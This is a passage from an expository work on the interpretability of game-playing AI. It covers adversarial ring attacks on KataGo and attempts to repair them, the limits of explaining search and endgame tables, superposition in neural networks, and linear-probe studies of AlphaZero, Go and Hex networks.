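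At layer 26, two or three channels differed between the two positions across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues kept the position fixed and compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on rings. The channels did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions, so they were unlikely to be reacting to just any change in the stones.

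This evidence shows where the error appears but not what causes it. It is a structural analysis, because Wang and colleagues recorded the activations but did not overwrite them. They noted that the versions trained on rings began to differ from the older ones before layer 26, especially around layers 21 and 22, so the channels at layer 26 may be passing on a mistake from an earlier layer. If copying the channels' values from the broken-ring position into the complete-ring position made KataGo judge the ring correctly, that would show that the channels are part of the cause. It would not show whether the error came from Wu's double counting or from another faulty method whose result appeared in the same channels.

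### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that Wu had selected and edited by hand, and that contained rings. By May 2023 the original attacker was winning only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and it lost all 400 games in a test with search.

Despite this apparent success, the repaired networks could still be beaten. A writer in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* had warned early on that they were probably still vulnerable if the attacker made the ring's capture unavoidable long before it happened. Training would have to extend what the networks had learned about the final positions to earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the example they published,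 the ring was on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and two systems they had trained themselves. The table below shows their results with the one from Wang and colleagues. Each row involves a different attacker, so the percentages can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
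|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that, unlike the others, did not use a ring. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating board positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against longer searches. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from a new cyclic attack to its training. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

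For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least a modest search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. Yet a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version. The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers them all.

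Tseng and colleagues conclude from the behaviour of Go programs that they fail to represent cyclic shapes, but the layer 26 channels do respond to whether a ring is complete. Both findings could be true if the channels encode an inflated estimate of the ring's safety but no information that identifies it as a ring.

The last row of the table reports a test of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network in which every point can draw on information from every other point in a single layer. The program does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, but it still lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have it.

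The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original attacker thirty times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.91%. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and newly trained attackers had defeated every repair in the table.

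With convolution ruled out as the sole explanation, Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their Go networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. Rings are rare in human games too, so this fits the other half of Wu's explanation, a shortage of examples. Both networks were smaller and weaker than KataGo, so the comparison is only suggestive.

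### Why ordinary play gave no warning

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Some developers had already seen Go networks misjudge rings in test positions, but it was not known that an opponent could produce such positions in game after game. Wang and colleagues were unaware of the problem until their attacker found it.

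If Wu's estimate is right, a method of judging groups that fails only on large rings would give the same answers as a correct method in more than 99.9% of natural games. Reading more of those games, or calculating statistics from them, would hardly have helped to reveal the fault. Many studies of the network's internal computation would have had the same difficulty. For example, a simple classifier trained on positions from ordinary games to read a group's safety from KataGo's activations could have scored very well whether the network used the faulty method or the correct one.

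The attacker succeeded because its training rewarded it for reaching positions that KataGo misjudged, however unnatural they were. This was a behavioural search, but it needed far more of the network's outputs than any spectator sees. Nobody had put a similar effort into looking for weaknesses inside KataGo, so the attack's success is not a fair comparison between behavioural search and internal analysis. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the same discussion as Wu that it was probably not very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. But a researcher would first have needed to know which positions to compare, and Wang and colleagues built the pairs for their activation study only after learning from the attack that rings mattered.

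## Why does full access to the program not explain its moves?

KataGo's difficulty with rings of stones went unexploited for years, even though anyone could download its code and network weights. Several separate obstacles make it hard to know why a program chose a move, even with full access to it, and any one of them can occur without the others.

### Too many positions to read

The simplest obstacle is the number of positions involved. A student can learn in an afternoon how a classical chess search works. It tries moves and replies, evaluates the positions at the end, and works back to choose the move that leaves the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. But the full explanation of a particular move is the whole set of positions the search evaluated. Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine according to Press and Golubev, evaluates millions of positions per second. Even at one million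 per second, a ten-second search evaluates ten million positions. A person reading one position per second without a break would need almost four months to read them all.

Most of these positions are irrelevant, so a short argument might be hidden among them. Sometimes there is one. Press and Golubev left positions with a forced mate out of their test because the engine's mating line already explains the move. Usually, though, even the shortest complete argument is enormous. To show that a move is best, a search has to find one good answer to each of the opponent's replies, and one good refutation of each alternative move. At about half the levels of the tree it must therefore consider every legal move. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the minimum in 1975. If every position has *b* legal moves and the search looks *d* plies ahead, the number of final positions it must evaluate is at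 least

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 30 legal moves and eight plies, this comes to 1,619,999 positions, out of 656 billion in the full tree. Real engines take shortcuts, such as skipping unpromising moves, so the figure doesn't describe Stockfish. It does show that a commentator who explains a quiet move in one sentence has replaced over a million positions with a generalisation, such as "Black's attack is too slow". The generalisation may well be true, but the search never used it.

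### Perfect play without ideas

An endgame table avoids the problem of volume, because choosing a move takes only a few look-ups. A program builds the table backwards, starting from positions where the game is decided. It marks every position from which the winning side can reach one of these in a single move. Then it marks the positions where every move by the defender leads to a marked position, and it repeats these steps until it finds nothing new. Each entry records who wins and in how many moves. The program plays the move that leads to the fastest win or, if it is losing, the slowest loss. Nothing about the method is hidden, and the full reason for a winning move is that no other move wins faster.

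That reason did not satisfy the masters who played against such a table in Toronto in 1977. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote an account by Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the table, which covered all of the roughly four million positions with king and queen against king and rook. Masters can ordinarily win with the queen against any human. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried repeatedly to beat the table's defence and failed. They wanted to know the key ideas behind it, but could not get them from the program or from Thompson. Michie concluded that "the program has no conceptual interface". Nothing in the table corresponds to an aim such as driving the king to the edge of the board.

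People can sometimes find ideas that a table does not contain. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* reports that Walter Browne, three times US champion, also failed to win with the queen. But ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a leading grandmaster, failed against the computer one day, worked out a strategy in bed that night, and won with flawless play the next morning.

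*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reported on the endgame scholar John Roycroft, who had played king and rook against king and knight without a mistake in an earlier test. He then studied the harder ending of two bishops against a knight, which specialists had thought drawn until Thompson's table showed that the bishops win, but he achieved only partial mastery. Roycroft divided a sample win into five phases and wrote that the fourth, which takes over twenty moves and appears in no textbook, at times shows "excruciating slowness and mystery".

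For queen against two bishops, with some hundred million positions, Roycroft sent thirteen masters and analysts a 71-move win with best play by both sides and asked them to describe its main features. Three replied, on condition of anonymity:

- One saw no phases, only recurring features, such as the queen's sudden moves far away from the black pieces.
- One saw four phases, the hardest of them lasting from move 24 to move 60.
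- One saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

The master who described four phases doubted that they were real. People "invent" phases and short manoeuvres, the master wrote, "but are they really there?" In the same reply, the master suggested that the order of the manoeuvres followed no organised pattern, and that teachers would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary", from which players could learn to win, even if more slowly.

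Three replies about one line of play are weak evidence. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten masters did not reply because the complexity had awed them, but those masters may have been busy. Still, the case separates two kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse. There is a complete and faithful explanation of how the table chose each move. But access to the table did not give the masters an explanation of why the moves win, in terms that a player could apply to the next position.

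Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that other programs could extract the missing concepts. One candidate was CIGOL, by their colleague Stephen Muggleton, which looks for new terms that shorten a list of examples. A user gave it two positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. It proposed a relation that covered both, labelled it p39, and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". The team had deliberately started with an easy concept, and the user could name it because they recognised it. If such a program found a useful relation in the 71-move win that no player had noticed, the user would have no name for it.

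### The human window

Van Emden and Vellino explain "the human window", a term in the subtitle of Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982). A program is in the window if people can both understand it and carry it out. A search that tries everything is easy to understand, but nobody can carry it out because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies. Anyone could look up moves in a printed endgame table, as in a telephone directory, but the entries don't include reasons for the moves. Programs fall between these extremes if they have a rule for each class of position or split an ending into stages with a goal for each.

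Michie wanted programs in the window so that people could supervise them, and he used chess endgames to learn how to build them. One of his examples was a Dutch steel mill that Hoogovens had automated in the 1970s, with human operators supervising it. The operators could not make sense of the controller's behaviour and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

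*High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) considers problems for which every short program is too slow and every fast one too large. Chess as a whole is such a problem, since a complete table would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. Van Emden and Vellino argued that the need to limit both time and memory pushes programmers towards programs between these extremes, which use classes of positions and goals, as people do. On this argument, balancing time and memory also tends to make a program easier to understand.

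They left neural networks out of the comparison, however. AlphaZero's network is vastly smaller than a complete table, and AlphaZero needs vastly less calculation than a complete search. It falls between the two in memory and computation, but players can't follow the form its knowledge takes. Compressing a game requires regularities, but they don't have to be ones that people already use.

### Three features in two units

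A programmer decides what each variable in a hand-written program means. Nobody assigns the meanings in a trained network, and they need not correspond to the network's individual parts. A *unit*, or neuron, produces one of the numbers in a layer, and a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. A network can represent each feature with a separate unit, but it can also spread several features over the same units.

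Suppose that a tiny chess network has three features to represent and only two units. It could use these activations:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open file | 1 | 0 |
| Exposed king | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Passed pawn | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph with one axis for each unit, the three features are arrows of equal length, 120° apart. If several features are present, their arrows add. To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the two results, and sets any negative total to zero.

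If an exposed king is the only feature present, the test for it gives 1 and the other two tests give −0.5, which is correct. If there is also an open file, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The tests for those two features each give 0.5 and the test for a passed pawn gives −1, which is still correct, though the signals are weaker. But if all three features are present, the arrows cancel and both activations are 0, just as if there were none. This arrangement uses one fewer unit but fails for one combination of features, which is worthwhile if that combination is rare.

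Suppose an analyst tries to work out what unit 2 does. Its activation rises for an exposed king, falls for a passed pawn and does not change for an open file. If the analyst ablates it, the network still detects open files perfectly, but an exposed king and a passed pawn now produce identical activations. Unit 2 helps the network tell these two features apart rather than representing a feature of its own, and the analyst could not describe that role without also considering unit 1.

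Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*, and they call representing more features than there are units *superposition*. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. A network could represent two features along the diagonals of a graph whose axes are the activations of two units. Both units would then be polysemantic, although the network had room to give each feature its own unit. The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* states the general difficulty in a heading, "Networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components".

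A common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few arrows chosen from a long list. In the example, a successful autoencoder would recover the three arrows in the table. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects this method with theories of coding in the brain and discusses how to measure whether the recovered features match human concepts.

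The results have been less clear in practice. *The Story So Far*, a history of the field, says that by 2024–2025 different teams were reporting different features for the same language model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post by Chris Potts of Stanford University, mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

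### Are networks easier to read than researchers assumed?

In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the evidence for superposition had been misread, reversing his earlier view. He had helped find the field's standard example of a polysemantic unit, one in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

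Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He then trained versions with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as we would expect from superposition.

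He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. He argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job and took on related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

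*Media Monitor* also reported two objections. Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because they measure different things. An analyst may know what makes each of a million neurons respond and still not know how they combine to produce one output. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the thresholds he chooses, such as how many of a neuron's weak responses he counts.

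The retrained InceptionV1 is his strongest evidence, since it shows that the tangling in one famously tangled layer was not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. Researchers should therefore try interpreting a game network's units directly before they train a second network to untangle them. Wang and colleagues had some success with the direct approach in KataGo, where only two or three of the 256 channels in a layer stood out when a ring was complete.

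But Cammarata's evidence comes from images and language, where people already have words for most of what a neuron might detect. Anyone can see that a set of photographs all show cars. A chess network could have a separate unit for each feature and still use features that no player has a word for. The program's choice of move would also still depend on a search through millions of positions.

### No answer key

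When a program plays better than everyone, no human can judge whether its explanations are right. The doubtful master in the queen-and-bishops experiment recognised this problem. This master had noticed only familiar manoeuvres, but said the computer might have shown new ones, and "for just this reason I have failed to perceive them".

Suppose a researcher labels a unit in a chess network "exposed king" because its activity matches grandmasters' judgments of the king's safety in 90% of positions. In the other 10%, the network may be wrong, the grandmasters may be wrong, or the unit may be tracking something else that usually goes with an exposed king, such as the number of checks available. Most people would assume that a weak network was wrong, but when the network is superhuman, the grandmasters' judgments can't show which explanation is right.

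Experts also don't reliably agree with each other. Press and Golubev asked titled players which of two explanations better accounted for one position being better than another. Two players who judged the same pair chose the same explanation 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even full agreement would show only that an explanation was plausible.

A reason can predict a program's moves well even if nothing in the program's code corresponds to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic example in "A Cure for the Common Code", a 1970s review of a book by Jerry Fodor. A chess programmer had said of a rival program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually chase its queen around the board, but no line of the code contained anything like "get the queen out early".

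A habit like this can have a simple cause. Suppose a program's evaluation adds a point for every square its pieces can move to. After both players have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's queen can move to four squares, but from h5 it could move to thirteen. The program will therefore tend to bring the queen out, although its code has no rule for queens in particular.

Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on explicit internal sentences. Someone who takes a strict version of that view can say that only the points and the search are real causes, and that the programmer's remark about the queen is a convenient summary. Dennett thought the remark described something real. "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that a pattern exists if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, even if the description has some exceptions. The remark is only a few words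 long, and it predicts a great deal about the program's games.

Both sides can accept the same code and the same games, but the analyst's choice of description still matters. In a position where a bishop would gain more squares than the queen, the rule about squares predicts the program's move correctly, while the remark about the queen does not. A programmer who searched the code for the queen rule would find nothing to fix, but one who stopped the program from counting the queen's squares would probably remove the habit. Dennett's view therefore seems right about the program's play, and the stricter view about faithful explanation. AlphaZero's advance of the rook's pawn could likewise be a real pattern in its games that no part of the network is responsible for.

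In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical machinery. The three Nim programs share a computational level but differ at the algorithmic one. The remark about the queen describes what a program does but not how, so it isn't an algorithmic explanation, however well it predicts.

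For a network like KataGo's, analysts know the top level fairly well, because the developers chose what the training rewards. They also have the whole bottom level, which is every number and every multiplication. They lack the algorithmic level in between. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only its feathers. Wu's suggestion that KataGo counts round a ring more than once is a claim about the algorithmic level, and downloading the whole network does not show whether it is true.

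## Do the networks contain the concepts that human players use?

Chess and Go players have words for many features of a position, such as pins, passed pawns, walls and ladders. Researchers have found that a simple classifier can detect many of these features from the activations of strong networks, including AlphaZero's, which was trained without human games. Showing that a network uses these features to choose its moves is much harder.

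### How a linear probe works

Researchers call the classifier a *linear probe*. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained thousands of them. They defined each concept as a function that returns a value for any position. Some return yes or no (does the player to move have both bishops?) and others return a number (how many more pawns does that player have?). They wrote 116 of these functions themselves and took others from the evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8. For each concept they then followed the same steps:

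1. Take up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculate the concept's value in each.
2. Run each position through the network, without search, and record the activations at one layer. In AlphaZero's network a layer has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.
3. Find weights that make a weighted sum of the activations match the concept's value as closely as possible. The network itself stays the same.
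4. Score the probe on 30,000 positions that played no part in fitting it.
5. Repeat this for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in its training.

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe's answer is

$$p = \sigma(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_m z_m + b)$$

where the z's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In the two-unit chess network described earlier, the next layer tested for an exposed king with a weighted sum of this kind, using the weights −0.5 and 0.87. An analyst who didn't know those weights could find similar ones by fitting a probe to labelled positions.

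The probe has to be simple because the board already determines the value of every concept. A powerful classifier could work out that value from the raw board, so its success would not be evidence about the network. A linear probe is too limited to calculate even the XOR of two binary digits, x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the probe answers 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To be right when only one digit is 1, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To be right when the digits are equal, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both conditions. But if a network calculates the XOR and stores it in one unit, a probe on that layer only has to read the unit.

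A good probe score therefore means little until researchers compare it with other scores. The first comes from a probe on the raw board. Piece counts, for example, can be read from every layer of AlphaZero, including the input, so finding them in later layers is not evidence that the network learned them. The second comes from a probe on an untrained network, whose random weights produce thousands of arbitrary mixtures of the input, some of which may help the probe. The third comes from a probe trained on random labels. If it could predict these labels on new positions, that would suggest a mistake in the experiment. McGrath and colleagues' probes scored zero on random labels at every layer.

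### What Go commentators mention

A programmer can define a wall of stones, but not *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative. Tomlin and colleagues therefore took labels for such terms from human comments. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms the comment contained. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls from the board itself.

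The researchers probed two networks. One learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

Any given term is absent from most comments, so a probe that always answered "not mentioned" would have high accuracy. Tomlin and colleagues instead used the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment doesn't. Suppose a probe for "ko" gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two positions whose comments contain the term, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three whose comments don't. The position whose comment contains the term scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing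 gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule-based patterns (mean) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Thirty commentators' terms (mean) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" (a threat to capture next move) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
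| "Sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| "Up" (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The rule-based patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers of both networks, while the commentators' terms were easiest to predict from later layers. This suggests that the terms correspond, at least loosely, to something the networks build up over several layers. The terms were also much easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design.

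The large difference between the first two rows comes mostly from the labels. Commentators often leave out an atari or an eye because the players can see it, and they discuss things that never happened in the game. For example, a stone is in atari when its group has one liberty, and the imitation network's input already includes the number of liberties. The probe for "atari" still scored only 0.69, because it was predicting whether a person would type the word. Some Go terms are also everyday English words, such as "up", "force" and "me" (a Japanese word for an eye).

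Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words as a control. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict overall, but one ordinary word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all of the Go terms. Evidently, a probe can predict a word from things that tend to accompany it. The three most predictable Go terms were "pincer", "joseki" (a standard local sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening). All three occur mainly early in a game, so a nearly empty board would be a useful clue. But a probe can also find that clue in the raw board, so the clue doesn't explain why probes did better on later layers.

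Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to read from the networks' activations, and they were easier to read in the self-play network than in the imitation network. Tomlin and colleagues also observed informally that the imitation network often played ladders wrongly, so the difference in activations matched a difference in play.

### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's concepts through a million training steps. They scored numerical concepts by r², the share of the variation in a concept's value that the probe accounts for. For many concepts, r² was low when the probe was applied to the raw board or the untrained network, and it stayed low until around 32,000 steps, when it began to climb quickly. In the trained network, it typically rose over the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75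 by the tenth layer even for Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its individual evaluations.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's predictions of that score were furthest off. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out before evaluating. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for them. The probe had therefore learned to predict Stockfish's score from activations that encoded something slightly different from that score.

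Another concept, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move, became more readable through to the end of the network. McGrath and colleagues took this as evidence that the network considers the opponent's next move. Other researchers have since trained probes to predict moves further ahead.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value network's output from the concepts. Material mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn. This part of the work is a behavioural analysis because it uses only positions and the network's evaluations of them.

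Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and the one at 32,000 evaluated it soundly. In his view, the version at 64,000 evaluated king safety better, and the one at 128,000 was better at distinguishing attacks that would succeed from those that would fail. His assessment agrees well with the order in which the concepts began to predict the value. Like Sadler and Regan, though, Kramnik described the games in the usual vocabulary of chess.

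Networks with the same concepts can prefer different moves, so a list of the concepts that a probe can read isn't enough to predict a network's choice. When McGrath and colleagues probed a second AlphaZero training run, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. But across four runs, two of the trained networks gave the Berlin Defence, a choice for Black in the Ruy Lopez opening, a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred to advance the a-pawn. Strong players consider the two moves about equally good, so neither preference is a mistake.

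Some concepts remained hard to read from any layer, including many about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero may still use them. McGrath and colleagues penalised probes for using many activations, to stop them from fitting chance patterns in the data, and this penalty can hide a concept that is spread over the board. In their example, a channel marks the square of any enemy queen that can be captured. A probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares to detect every case, but a probe limited to a few weights would cover only the squares where queens are captured most often.

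McGrath and colleagues also looked for concepts outside their own list, using a method that compresses each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. Some of the 720 patterns were easy to recognise. One showed the diagonal moves available to bishops and queens, up to three squares away in earlier layers and further in later ones. Another counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Since the scores for familiar concepts had usually levelled off before these layers, the researchers concluded that the layers must be selecting moves or computing things outside their list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a later search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

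### Do deeper layers become less human?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) gave a more dramatic account of the later layers. They probed four of the 18 layers of a 270-million-parameter transformer for six concepts. The transformer, built by Ruoss and colleagues, plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The best probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically 50–65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They concluded that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets better at chess.

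They also tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of their best method with probes trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
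| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss as 10–20%, but in these figures it ranges from about 4 to 11 percentage points. They attribute it to the network's memorising patterns instead of learning concepts. The loss could equally come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes only on Chess960 positions, some did even worse, which they took as a sign that these positions are harder for the network. But 240 positions are very few for training a probe on a layer that produces 1,024 numbers for each symbol of its input. Their most flexible probe, which could combine information from the whole input, was the least accurate,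 as we would expect if there were too little data.

A bigger problem for the claim about alien representations is that all the layers belong to the same network, so comparing early layers with late ones doesn't compare a weak player with a strong one. The main results also lack the comparisons with the raw board and an untrained network that McGrath and colleagues made. The early layers are close to the raw board, so the high scores there may mean only that the concepts are easy to guess from where the pieces stand.

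McGrath and colleagues found a similar decline in AlphaZero for a few concepts, including threats and the difference in material. They suggested that the network uses this information in a further calculation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The arithmetical Nim program, for example, could erase the XOR total once it has found the right heap, without changing its move. An analyst who probed the program's memory just before it moved would then find no XOR total, although the move depended on it.

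Comparing the same network at different stages of training is a better test of whether networks become less human as they get stronger. The results for AlphaZero are mixed. Most concepts became easier to read from the network as it improved. But after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's evaluation of material became harder to read from the later layers, and the match with Stockfish's evaluation of threats also weakened late in training. This may only mean that AlphaZero was moving away from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation is just one version of human knowledge.

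### Does the network use what a probe can read?

The main objection to all of these results is that a probe can detect information that the network never uses, such as the spare number circles in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that a probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together in those positions.

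Many chess concepts are hard to read from the raw board or the untrained network, but training made them readable from the network's activations. The network is unlikely to have learned to compute so many of them for no purpose, so the activations probably have something to do with playing chess. But this reasoning would apply equally if the network used a related quantity instead of the concept itself.

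Another reply is to test whether the program plays as though it understands the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) does this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The paper studies an AlphaZero-style program that plays on a 9 × 9 board and, as Black, won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program.

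Hex players have names for useful arrangements of stones. In a *bridge*, two stones of the same colour don't touch but have two empty neighbouring cells in common. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. Lovering and colleagues probed for the bridge and eight other concepts, with a control designed for board games. They moved the contents of every cell to a random new location, using the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards contain as much information as the originals, but the cells that form a bridge are scattered. The difference in the probe's accuracy between the two sets measures how well the network represents the concept as it appears in Hex. For all nine concepts, the probe was more accurate on the original boards. Concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to read from the final layers, and those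 with a longer-term use from the middle layers.

For the tests of play, Lovering and colleagues built positions in which the program had to use the concept or lose. For example, the opponent might have just moved into a bridge that was the last link in the program's chain across the board. The positions had to be forced because the program gets no reward for winning quickly. From one winning position they examined, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Failing to complete a bridge in a won game therefore would not show that the program didn't recognise it.

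The program learned to pass the tests for the seven concepts that help a player connect stones. The other two concepts concern *dead* cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and *captured* cells, which one player effectively owns already. Playing in either kind of cell wastes a move. The probes could detect these concepts, yet at the end of training the program still played in such cells in about 25% of tests. The information seems to be present but unused. But a wasted move makes no difference when the game is already won, so using the information may not have helped the program.

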